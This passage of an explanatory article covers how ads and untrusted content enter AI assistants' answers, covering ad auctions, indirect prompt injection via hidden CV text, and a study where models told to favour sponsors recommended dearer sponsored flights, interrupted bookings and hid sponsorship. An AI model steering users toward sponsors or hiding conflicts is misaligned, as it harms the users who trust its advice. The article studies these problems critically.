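# Keeping paid placements and untrusted content out of an AI assistant's trusted voice

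## What an assistant's answer is made of, and who can get into it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Claude, is a product that uses a large language model to answer questions or carry out tasks in conversation. Assistants can now search the web and look up prices, and several show advertising, so a reply may contain material from people the user has never heard of, some of whom want to sell something. Because the whole reply has the same tone, a user who trusts the assistant may also trust a seller's claim without noticing that a seller made it. Whether anyone can prevent this depends a good deal on how the assistant produces a reply.

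A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing so that, given the text so far, it can calculate how likely each possible next token is. A token may be a whole word or part of one; *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) gives the example of "unbelievable", which might be split into three. A model typically has a stock of around 100,000 tokens, according to *MadAgents* (2026). Software draws one token at random, weighted by the calculated probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that means "stop". Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

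The model itself stores nothing between exchanges. It relies only on the parameters set during training and the text that the assistant's software supplies each time. The most text it can process at once is called its context window.

### The laptop question

When a student types "Which budget laptop should I buy?" and adds that she can spend $500, her words are a small part of what the model receives.

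The system prompt comes before them. It is a set of instructions from the provider (the company that runs the assistant) about the model's role and how it should answer. The student normally doesn't see it. The model also receives the earlier turns of the conversation and, in some products, notes from past chats.

The assistant's training ended some time ago and laptop prices change weekly, so it searches. In retrieval, software finds passages relevant to the question and copies them into the context window. *Interface on demand* (2025) presents retrieval as a way around the window's limited size. The material won't all fit, so the software picks a small part of it, and sellers want to be in that part. For the student, the software might bring back a magazine's ranking of cheap laptops, a forum thread and a manufacturer's product page. The magazine may earn a commission when readers buy through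 its affiliate links, and the most enthusiastic person in the forum may work for the manufacturer.

The model can also make a tool call, in which it writes the name of a function and the details the function needs. For example, it might request a price lookup for the Larkfield 14, an invented laptop. The provider's software runs the function and puts the data it returns, called the tool result, into the context window. The model may then call more tools until it has what the task requires. A price lookup may draw on a merchant feed, a list in which shops supply the names, prices, stock levels and descriptions of their own goods. The result might therefore contain a price of $479, the words "in stock" and the words "a student favourite". The price is easy to check at the checkout, but "a student favourite" is the shop's opinion of its own product, and it arrives in the same record as the price.

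An answer may also come with an ad. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with ads. It labels the ads as sponsored and keeps them separate from the "organic answer". A separate ad like this need not pass through the model. To put an ad in the answer's own sentences, a platform usually has to give the model the advertiser's message as well.

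The organic answer, a term taken from search engines, is the one the assistant would give if nobody had paid to influence it. It can still rely on sources with an interest in the answer, such as the manufacturer's page or a forum post by an employee.

### One stream of text

When the model starts its reply, the window may hold text from the provider, the student, a magazine, strangers in a forum, a manufacturer and a shop. The software has joined all of it into a single sequence of tokens.

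Chat models use a template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where each turn starts and ends. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) prints the template for Qwen3, a family of language models. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the assistant's turn, where the model starts writing. In the paper's experiment, the user's turn contains both a document and a question about the document, with a one-word heading above the document and a blank line below it. The markers therefore show whose turn it is, but not who wrote each sentence in it. They are also tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text.

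A programmer can give a database engine a command and a customer's name separately, so that nothing typed in the name field ever runs as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against expecting the same of language models. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. This is indirect prompt injection, in which content the model reads contains hidden instructions that it may follow as if its user had given them. A laptop page could contain similar instructions. The model doesn't separate commands from data as a database can. Inside it "there is only ever 'next token'", says the NCSC's David C, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix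 this vulnerability.

That is a fair description of the machinery but a little stark as a description of behaviour, because developers train models to treat the roles differently. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) measured how well models keep track of who wrote what when nobody is attacking them. The study gave 20 models 300 editing jobs. Each message contained an instruction, a pasted text and, on the next line, a casual remark from the user that had nothing to do with the text. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text. In one revised technical question, the user's comment about having barely slept became "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified".

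The models merged the remark at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Larger models were not obviously better, since Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest tested, had the lowest rate, while GPT-5.6-sol merged the remark 32% of the time. Putting a blank line before the remark did not significantly lower the rate in any model. Explicit markers around the pasted text did lower it significantly, from 19% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers brought both rates to zero.

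These are editing tasks, and the stray words came from the user herself, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to shopping answers. But one result is relevant to the laptop, because a shop's "student favourite" fits very well in the middle of a list of specifications. When the stray comment suited its surroundings, like a code comment after code, 17 of the 20 models absorbed it significantly more often. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 19% to 56%. Panthi and colleagues caution that the fitting comments also differed in meaning from the casual ones, so the cause is somewhat uncertain.

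### One speaker

A page of search results visibly has many authors. Each result shows a site's name and some of its text. A reader can see that one link leads to the manufacturer and another to a magazine, and can discount the manufacturer's praise before reading it. The search engine chose the order of the results, but the authors remain responsible for their claims.

A user reads in an assistant's reply that "the Larkfield 14 has the best battery life at this price." The claim may come from a laboratory test, a brochure or a line in a merchant feed, but the wording is the same in each case because the model has rephrased its source. The sentence is in the assistant's voice, meaning the text or speech that a user takes to be the assistant's own judgement. Because this definition depends on what the user believes, a sentence can be in the assistant's voice even if an advertiser supplied every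 fact in it, and an ad under the reply is outside that voice only if the user recognises it as an ad. Links to sources restore some of what a search page shows about where claims come from, but the assistant still chooses what to mention and how to phrase it.

Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (January 2026) describes Google's results as full of sites that exist to drive traffic to Amazon sales, and of paid placements that a reader cannot always tell from the rest. The essay argues that conversation makes matters worse because an assistant can respond to a person's particular questions and worries, and it compares this to the difference between reading a textbook and talking with its author. When an assistant recommends an airline or a hotel chain for a holiday, the traveller cannot tell whether it is the best choice or whether the company pays for each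 mention.

### Three sources of unwanted influence

If someone improperly put the Larkfield 14 into the reply, the remedy differs greatly depending on who did it. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish an advertiser who pays the platform, a platform that favours its own products, and an outsider who influences the model without the platform's cooperation. The student sees the same sentence in each case.

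In the advertiser's case, the platform has a contract with the laptop's maker and knows who paid and for what. The student doesn't know this, so the remedy is for the platform to disclose it.

A platform that favours its own goods has no advertiser to name and no payment to report. Microsoft, for instance, sells laptops and runs Copilot, which gives it a motive to favour its own laptops but isn't evidence that Copilot does so. If an assistant did favour its owner's laptops, disclosing this would help the student a little, but it wouldn't help the rival maker whose better laptop was never mentioned. Because the harm is to competition, Qiu and Mei assign it to antitrust enforcement.

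The outsider might publish a dozen fake reviews for retrieval to find, or rewrite a product description until models favour it. The platform has not agreed to this and may not know about it, so a duty to disclose would not help, and the person who planted the text is unlikely to admit it. The remaining defence is platform security, which means keeping such content out or limiting what it can do once it is in.

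Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. The magazine with affiliate links takes money from shops, but the assistant that repeats its ranking may receive none, in which case the platform has no payment to disclose. A fraudster who buys an ad is both a customer and an intruder, and labeling the ad as sponsored would be accurate but wouldn't protect users from the fraud.

For all three sources Qiu and Mei define influence in the same way, as a difference between two probabilities:

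$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

Here *x* is the product, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the situation and *π* the intervention, such as a payment or a planted page. The *do* indicates that someone has actively made the change, and the empty set means no intervention. Suppose the assistant recommends the Larkfield 14 to students like this one in 20 conversations out of 100 when nobody interferes, and in 35 after the maker pays. The influence is then 15 percentage points. The student can't detect this from the single reply she gets, and she may be one of the 20 who would have received the recommendation anyway. The second term can be hard to estimate, because if a provider has trained a preference for its own goods into the model, there may be no version without that preference to compare it with.

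The definition covers influence whether or not it is bad. Qiu and Mei grant that people with little time and too much information may gain from a system that points them to relevant products, and a student with $500 might be glad to hear of a discount. They worry about how to tell that kind of help from advice with a conflict of interest.

### Ads in assistants by late 2026

Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with ads in 2024, and Microsoft's Copilot followed a few months later. By January 2026, as Schneier on Security noted, ads were also appearing in Amazon's Rufus chatbot and, increasingly, in AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search. OpenAI started testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan.

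Growth since then has been fast. On 31 August the company announced, in OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, against the 20,000 that The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives for late August. The October figure covers everyone who has advertised since the launch, so the number active at any one time may be lower. The ads were by then available in 89 countries. (The Information has 83, but its own September figure of 63 plus the 26 new countries makes 89.)

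ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, but not all of them see ads, because the more expensive plans have none and OpenAI withholds them from users it believes to be under 18. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by July. The separate Gemini app reached a billion in October, though Rijo (2026) points out in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Alphabet's results don't mention advertising there. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Qiu and Mei found in May 2026 that, where the big platforms sold ads, their official documentation described labelled units visibly distinct from the text of the answer.

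## How paid placements are put beside or inside an answer

A paid placement is any content that an assistant shows, ranks higher or words more favourably because someone pays for it. Some companies keep paid placements out of their assistants. Others sell ads and put them in marked units, some closer to the answer than others. Economists have also worked out ways to sell space inside the answer's sentences.

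### Assistants without ads

In a February 2026 post, *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude, and that advertisers would not influence Claude's replies or place products in them. The company also objects to ads that stay outside the answer. Its example is a person who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers can simply explore the causes, while one that depends on ads also has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic left open the possibility of changing the policy, provided it explained why. It earns its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gives up less revenue by refusing ads than a company with a billion mostly free users would. It also ran a Super Bowl commercial against ads in AI products, which Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) describes as a swipe at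 OpenAI.

In late 2024, Perplexity began selling sponsored follow-up questions, which appeared among the suggestions for what to ask next. The advertiser paid for the question, and Perplexity's own system wrote the answer. In February 2026, the company told the Financial Times that it was moving away from ads because they would make users doubt its answers. By August, *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) listed Perplexity as having stopped selling ads entirely.

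### A card below the answer

ChatGPT's standard ad is a card below the reply that always has the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link to a landing page. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) thought the first of these ads looked "harmless enough" and compared them to Google's earliest ads 25 years before.

OpenAI described the system behind the card in October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives the steps, and OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains what the advertiser supplies. For the student with $500 to spend on a laptop, the steps would be roughly as follows.

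1. The ad system reads the conversation. If she has left personalisation on, it also uses signals from her wider use of ChatGPT. It turns all this into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can find similar texts quickly. Advertisers never see the queries, and OpenAI has no plans to report results prompt by prompt, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

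2. The system looks for ads that might match. It considers the ad's text and landing page, along with the advertiser's context hints, which are descriptions of conversations where the ad would be relevant. A laptop maker might write "students choosing a first laptop on a tight budget". A hint can run to 280 characters, and it guarantees nothing, because the system doesn't treat it as a keyword that must match.

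3. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and nominates candidates.

4. Further checks remove ads that are ineligible, irrelevant or unlikely to interest her. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within their budgets and take out duplicates.

5. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.

6. A last check drops any ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. ChatGPT shows what is left below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by a different model.

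*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the model as an "orchestrator" that interprets the conversation and runs auctions. This is compatible with EconoTimes' account, in which the model proposes names and a separate auction tool sets the price.

The ad services, models and code are separate from those that write the reply, so a fault in the ad system doesn't delay the answer. The card reaches the app as a separate piece of data. If the description is accurate, the model that recommends a laptop has no advertiser's message in its context window while it writes. This is good evidence for answer independence, the property that an answer is the same whichever advertisers are bidding. However, the description is the seller's account of its own system, and outsiders need audits to check it.

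Keeping the ad code separate also doesn't stop advertising from influencing the model more slowly, through training. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model that a company had trained to bring in advertising revenue. Such a model could favour advertisers even without access to their bids. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, which would rule this out, but no one can confirm that claim from the ad system's design.

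### How the auction sets a price

OpenAI calls its auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". It hasn't published the formula, which may differ from the textbook version, but the textbook version shows what the two terms mean. Each advertiser *i* bids an amount *b* for a click, and the platform estimates a relevance *r*, often the chance that the user will click:

$$\text{score}_i = b_i \times r_i \qquad\qquad \text{price per click} = \frac{\text{score of the runner-up}}{r_{\text{winner}}}$$

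Suppose the maker of the Larkfield 14 is advertiser A and a rival is advertiser B. (Real click rates are far lower than these, but the bids are in the range of $3 to $5 that OpenAI recommends to beginners.)

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4.00 | 0.5 | 2.0 | wins, pays 1.8 / 0.5 = $3.60 |
| B | $3.00 | 0.6 | 1.8 | loses, pays nothing |

The multiplication reflects what the platform can expect to earn. If A pays only for clicks and half the people who see its ad click it, a $4 bid is worth up to $2 each time the ad appears. The second-price rule charges A the lowest bid that would have matched B's score.

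With this rule, an advertiser does best by bidding what a click is worth to it. Suppose a click is worth $4 to A. If A bids $3.50, its score falls to 1.75 and it loses a click it could have had for $3.60. If it bids $5, the price stays at $3.60, but A risks paying more than $4 if another rival pushes the price up. This argument holds for a single ad. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a trial in which several advertisers share one unit. With several places for sale, charging each winner according to the score just below it no longer guarantees that bidding the true value is the best strategy.

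A more relevant ad can also win with a lower bid. If B's relevance were 0.7, its score would be 2.1, and it would win and pay 2.0 / 0.7, or about $2.86. If B's relevance stayed at its original value and A raised its own from 0.5 to 0.6, A's price would drop from $3.60 to $3.00. Advertisers therefore gain from making an ad fit the conversation more closely, and so does the platform if more people click.

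OpenAI has begun to do some of that fitting itself. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) describes an automated process that may change an advertiser's headline, resize its images, alter its link or translate its text to make the ad more relevant. A Korean report, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), mentions a feature that adjusts ad copy to the conversation. The card stays below the answer, but its wording can more closely match what the student has just read.

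### An introduction in the assistant's manner

Microsoft's Copilot also puts ads after the answer, in a block of their own. Microsoft adds what it calls an "ad voice", a short generated passage that explains how the ads relate to the conversation. Under the laptop answer, the passage might be "Since you want something under $500, these offers could suit you" (invented wording). The offers come from advertisers and are labeled, but Microsoft's system generates the sentence that connects them to the student's question, and that sentence sounds much like the answer above it.

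ChatGPT's card now has a generated introduction too, so the two designs differ less than they once did. In both, the platform's software writes a sentence to present a paid placement. That sentence carries more of the assistant's voice if it gives the student a reason to want the product than if it merely announces the ad.

### Ads around and within a summary

Google shows generated summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search pages. It tells advertisers that ads can appear above, below or within an AI Overview, and it has described placing ads below AI Mode's responses and integrating them into the responses. As *LLM Ads Explained* points out, Google and Microsoft both draw such ads from advertisers' existing campaigns, so an ad can appear there even if the advertiser didn't plan it.

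An advertiser whose ad appears "within" a summary gets a labelled unit between parts of the generated text, but doesn't buy the wording of the summary itself. Readers can finish a ChatGPT answer and ignore the card underneath. When the ad is in the middle of a summary, they have to pass it to reach the next paragraph, and they may mistake the products in it for part of the list they were reading.

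### Conversations with a sponsor's agent

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents with selected advertisers in the United States. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes an ad that opens a conversation with "a business-sponsored agent" when a user clicks it. If the student clicked a Larkfield ad, she could tell the agent what she needs, ask about battery life or memory, and follow a link to the maker's site. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes OpenAI's assurance that the conversation is labeled and separate from both ChatGPT's independent answers and the user's original chat.

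It is hard to say how close this is to the answer text. The original answer is untouched, and the student has chosen to talk to a seller. However, everything the agent tells her is advertising, and it reaches her in the same app and form of conversation that she uses for disinterested advice. The Next Web (2026) warned in April, about an earlier plan for conversational ads in ChatGPT, that a dialogue imitating the assistant's interface might make advertising harder to tell from ordinary answers than any earlier format from Google or Meta. The student also has to remember a label at the top of a conversation for longer than a label on a card, because she may still be relying on it twenty messages later.

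### Ads written into the text

A blended ad is a paid placement written into the sentences of the answer. The large platforms' documents don't describe selling blended ads, but a sponsor can get into the answer without paying the assistant's owner. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* reports that TIME has created machine-readable articles for programs that collect web pages for AI systems, and that brands can pay to include information in them. An assistant that retrieves such an article may use the sponsor's information but leave out the label marking it as sponsored. Perplexity has reportedly blocked TIME's sponsored content, calling the approach potential cloaking, which means showing reviewers one page and the intended audience another.

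Economists and computer scientists have designed auctions in which a platform would sell places in generated text. The designs differ in what the advertiser buys, which determines how clearly the paid text can be separated from the rest of the answer and labeled.

**Tokens.** Duetting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, let advertisers bid for influence over each token of the text. Each advertiser brings a model of its own, with its own probabilities for the next token. The simplest of their rules averages these probabilities and weights each advertiser by its share of the total bids:

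$$q(t) = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\; p_i(t)$$

Here *p* is the probability that advertiser *i*'s model gives to token *t*, and *q* is the probability that the auction uses for that token. Suppose a laptop maker bids $3 and a shop bids $1. The maker's model gives "Larkfield" (treated as one token) a 60% chance of being next, and the shop's model gives it 20%. The maker bid $3 of the $4 total, so its model gets three quarters of the weight, and the auction gives "Larkfield" a chance of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 50%. With equal bids it would be 40%.

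A second rule averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so a word that any one advertiser's model gives a near-zero probability also becomes very unlikely in the mixture. For either rule, the paper requires a higher bid to move the mixture towards what the bidder prefers, and shows that this condition allows payments similar to those in a second-price auction.

If a platform wrote answers this way, it couldn't separate the ad from the rest of the answer, because payment would have shifted the odds of every word, including words that have nothing to do with a product. In the paper's own demonstration, though, an airline and a resort share a single piece of advertising copy about Hawaii, and a platform could put all of it under one label.

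**Segments.** *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) describes running a separate auction for each segment of the output, such as a sentence or paragraph. Software retrieves an ad at random, with a probability proportional to its bid times its relevance, and the model writes the segment with that ad in its prompt. With the scores from the laptop auction, A would win 2.0 / 3.8 of the time, or about 53%, and B would win 47%. The random draw spreads the space more evenly than the textbook auction, in which B gets nothing. The paper proves that this rule maximises a measure of welfare that balances efficiency against fairness among advertisers.

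The platform would know which ad went into which segment and could mark that segment as sponsored. But the model mixes the advertiser's material with its own inside the segment, so a reader who sees the label still can't tell which parts to discount. In the experiments, auctioning segments one by one tended to bring in more revenue, while choosing several ads together and letting the model arrange them produced better text.

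**Summaries.** *Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024) considers a paragraph that summarises several ads at once. The auction sets how prominent each ad should be, for instance how many words it gets, and the language model writes the paragraph to match. A separate model predicts how users will respond, so that the auction can choose a good allocation before the language model writes the text. Since the paragraph contains only advertising, it can sit in its own labelled unit, separate from the organic answer. But it removes the boundaries between advertisers, so a reader who finds an exaggeration may not know which company to blame, or whether the model made it up.

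**Insertion afterwards.** In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model finishes its answer before a separate step places a disclosed ad at a suitable point in the text. Advertisers bid on "genres", broad groups of related topics, so they don't need to see the student's conversation and the system doesn't need to collect new bids while she waits. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction, the winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. A language model scores how well an ad suits the surrounding text, and its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.66).

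Of the four designs, only this one produces a complete organic answer before adding the ad. A platform could store both versions, and an auditor could delete the ad and check that the remaining text matches the original. But the system still looks for the place where the ad fits best, and an ad that fits well is easier to mistake for part of the advice. So the design can keep the advertiser from changing the rest of the answer, but the advertiser can still gain credibility from the ad's placement within it.

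### The pull of revenue

The main commercial case for ads is that someone has to pay for free use. OpenAI argues that ads help fund the computing behind the Free and Go plans, which gives more people access to better models. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI also says that many users are in the middle of a decision, when a relevant offer may help them. For one advertiser, WeightWatchers, winning a customer cost 15.3% less through ChatGPT than through paid search, according to measurement data cited in *OpenAI to test ads during ChatGPT image generation in US this month* (Rijo, 2026).

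OpenAI's leaders were slow to accept this argument. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called advertising "a last resort" in October 2024. In an August 2025 interview quoted by Digiday, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, still praised the product for having "no other stakeholder in the middle".

Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives OpenAI's goals as $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Even if the ad business had earned at August's rate of $1 billion a year since its February launch, it would have taken in less than $0.6 billion by the end of August. To reach the 2026 goal, it would then need more than $1.9 billion in four months, which is nearly six times August's rate. The 2030 goal is a hundred times August's rate. The price of a thousand views fell from $60 in February to as little as $25 by April, and OpenAI has signed deals with two ad-technology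 firms to fill unused space, as The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports. Unused space and falling prices give OpenAI a strong reason to look for ads that more people will act on, especially since advertisers in most campaigns already pay for clicks or other results.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the ad tests began, wrote in the New York Times that she expected the first ads to follow the company's principles but feared that later ones would not, because the ad business would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules. Battelle saw room for this in the launch announcement, where OpenAI reserved the right to add new formats and "new ways for businesses to interact with consumers". By August OpenAI was writing about "more native ways", and Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* found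 job listings that mentioned native, conversational and interactive ads.

So far the record supports part of this objection. In April OpenAI's help pages said that ads did not appear after a user generated an image, as Rijo notes. In October OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a picture ad that would run first during image creation. Between February and October the small card gained a larger image version, a carousel of products and an agent that talks. All of these formats have been labeled and kept outside the answer, and OpenAI lists independent answers among the things that "will always remain true". The pressure has therefore led to more ads in more places, but there is no known case of an advertiser paying for an answer's wording.

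OpenAI also has a commercial reason to stop there, since users who distrust the answers may leave. In March the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from its ads, but it didn't publish the figures. The risk of losing users discourages clumsy blending more than skilful blending, because users can react only to ads they notice, and they may mistake a well-blended ad for ordinary advice.

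## What models do when told to favour a sponsor

A company can get a sponsor into an assistant's answers without an auction, by naming the sponsor in the system prompt. Many businesses build assistants on models rented from firms such as OpenAI or Anthropic and write their own system prompts. If an electronics shop adds "Please favour Larkfield laptops" to its prompt, the model receives that line before a customer's question, and any recommendation it writes may lean towards Larkfield. The shop doesn't have to retrain the model or supply advertising copy.

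The student sees only her own messages and the replies. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, a developer's instructions outrank a user's, and users may not know those instructions exist.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how 23 models respond to an instruction like the shop's. Their experiments more closely resemble the assistants that travel sites such as Expedia and Booking.com already run, which have to please customers and also earn money from what they recommend. The experiments don't describe how ads work in ChatGPT, which keeps them outside the answer.

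### Seven conflicts of interest

Wu and colleagues started from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a cooperative conversation expect each other to follow four maxims. Quality means not stating what you believe to be false or can't support. Quantity means giving as much information as the other person needs and no more. The other two are relevance and manner (being brief and clear). For each maxim, the researchers looked for ways a sponsor's money might lead an assistant to break it.

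| Situation | Serves the user | Serves the company | Maxims at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal products, the sponsored one dearer | Recommend the cheaper one | Recommend the sponsored one | Relevance |
| User asks to buy from a non-sponsor | Complete the purchase | Suggest the sponsor instead | Relevance |
| User is choosing between a sponsored and a non-sponsored product | Describe both honestly | Lie or use flowery language | Quality, manner |
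| Assistant recommends a sponsored product | Disclose the sponsorship | Leave it out | Quantity, manner |
| The sponsored product has a flaw | Mention the flaw | Hide it | Quantity, manner |
| Assistant can do a task that a sponsor also sells | Do the task | Send the user to the sponsor | Manner |
| A relevant sponsor would probably harm the user | Leave it out | Recommend it | Relevance |

Several of these behaviours also resemble practices that US law forbids. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but depends on undisclosed payments. It has also objected to prices that leave out compulsory fees and to repeated prompts that wear people down.

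### Two flights to Mumbai

In the main experiment, a customer of a booking site wants to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The system prompt names three sponsoring airlines and includes an instruction to "prioritize displaying" their flights, or one of two similar wordings. The researchers drew the airlines at random for each trial so that a model's brand preferences wouldn't distort the results. The model then receives two flight options and has to suggest one. The sponsored flight costs between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other between $500 and $699. The sponsored flight therefore costs 1.7 to 3 times as much, though Wu and colleagues call it almost twice as expensive.

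Each combination of model, customer type (apparently well-off or not) and reasoning setting had 100 trials. With reasoning on, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

Averaged over these conditions, 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight with reasoning on, so its average implies a rate of about 56% with reasoning off.

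Larger and newer models were better in some families and worse in others. They favoured the customer much more than their predecessors did in the Claude and Gemini families, somewhat more in the GPT family, and less in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

### Richer customers and dearer tickets

The models recommended the sponsored flight to apparently well-off customers 64.1% of the time and to the others 48.6%. Reasoning raised the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 percentage points and lowered it for the others by 9, although the decrease was not statistically significant across all models.

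Gemini 3 Pro had one of the largest gaps between well-off and less well-off customers, but the paper gives its rate for the less well-off as 27% in the introduction, 0% in the main results and 8% in an appendix. The 8% figure is the most plausible. It is paired with a 65% rate for well-off customers, and those two rates produce the 37% average and 57-point gap given in the main results.

The customer descriptions differed in the reason for the trip as well as in wealth. The neurosurgeons and senior attorneys were flying to a concert, a retreat or a holiday, while the warehouse and fast-food workers had a family emergency or trouble with a landlord. These different reasons may therefore explain some of the gap.

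A second test avoids this problem by stating how much money the customer has, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the site earns (1%, 10% or 20%). Wu and colleagues fitted each model's choices to a logistic formula:

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, *w* is the customer's money and *r* is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient *β* measures how much the model responds to the customer's loss, *γ* measures how much it responds to the company's gain, and the baseline *α* measures how strongly it favours the sponsor apart from these two effects. If the sponsored ticket costs $1,350 and the other costs $600, the extra $750 is 15% of a customer's money if they have $5,000, but less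 than 0.4% if they have $200,000. At a 10% commission, the company earns $135 from the sponsored ticket.

Most models responded to the customer's loss, but few responded consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5 and found the same. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 points, while increasing the customer's money from $500 to $200,000 raised it by about 80. Most of that rise came between $500, which is too little to buy the sponsored ticket, and $5,000, which is enough. GPT-3.5 seems to have reacted to the word "sponsoring" and to whether the customer could pay, but hardly at all to the size of the commission.

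When customers could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. When customers could afford neither, the average rose to 31.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning reached 93.3% for less well-off customers.

### Interrupting a booking

In the next experiment, the customer has already chosen a flight with an airline that isn't a sponsor and asks to book it. The model can help or bring up the sponsored flight first. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the replies. The figures below are averages over the conditions tested, and the last two columns count only the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

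| Model | Brought up the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 88% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74% | 2% | 98% |

The 94% figure for GPT-5.1 in the paper's abstract comes from a single condition, in which customers were less well-off and the model had reasoning on. The figures for Claude 4.5 Opus are less certain. With reasoning on, it brought up the sponsored flight for 56% of less well-off customers and 69% of well-off ones according to the paper's results table, but 28% and 50% according to the accompanying text.

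Since the researchers assigned sponsors at random, a neutral description should favour the sponsored flight at most half the time, even before considering its price. Grok 4.1 Fast favoured it 96% of the time, so it was promoting the sponsor. But no model made a detectable false statement about cost, duration or stops, and most of the newer models gave the price. Qwen 3 Next left the price out in 24% of cases on average, and in 29% when the customer was less well-off and reasoning was on.

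The models left out the sponsorship far more often, at a rate of 65% across all of them. For GPT-5.1, the two rates together mean that about 78% of customers who asked to book one flight were told about a more expensive one but not that its airline was a sponsor. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never talked up the sponsored flight, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A customer could compare the two prices but would have no reason to ask why the model mentioned the second flight.

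### Homework help and payday loans

The last experiments used a gentler instruction, to promote the sponsors "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit".

In one test, the user wanted help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model tried to solve the problem itself every time, so none withheld help to send the user to a sponsor. Many also promoted a sponsor in their replies. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did. The paper gives two figures for Gemini 3 Pro, 39% in the results section and 31% in the introduction.

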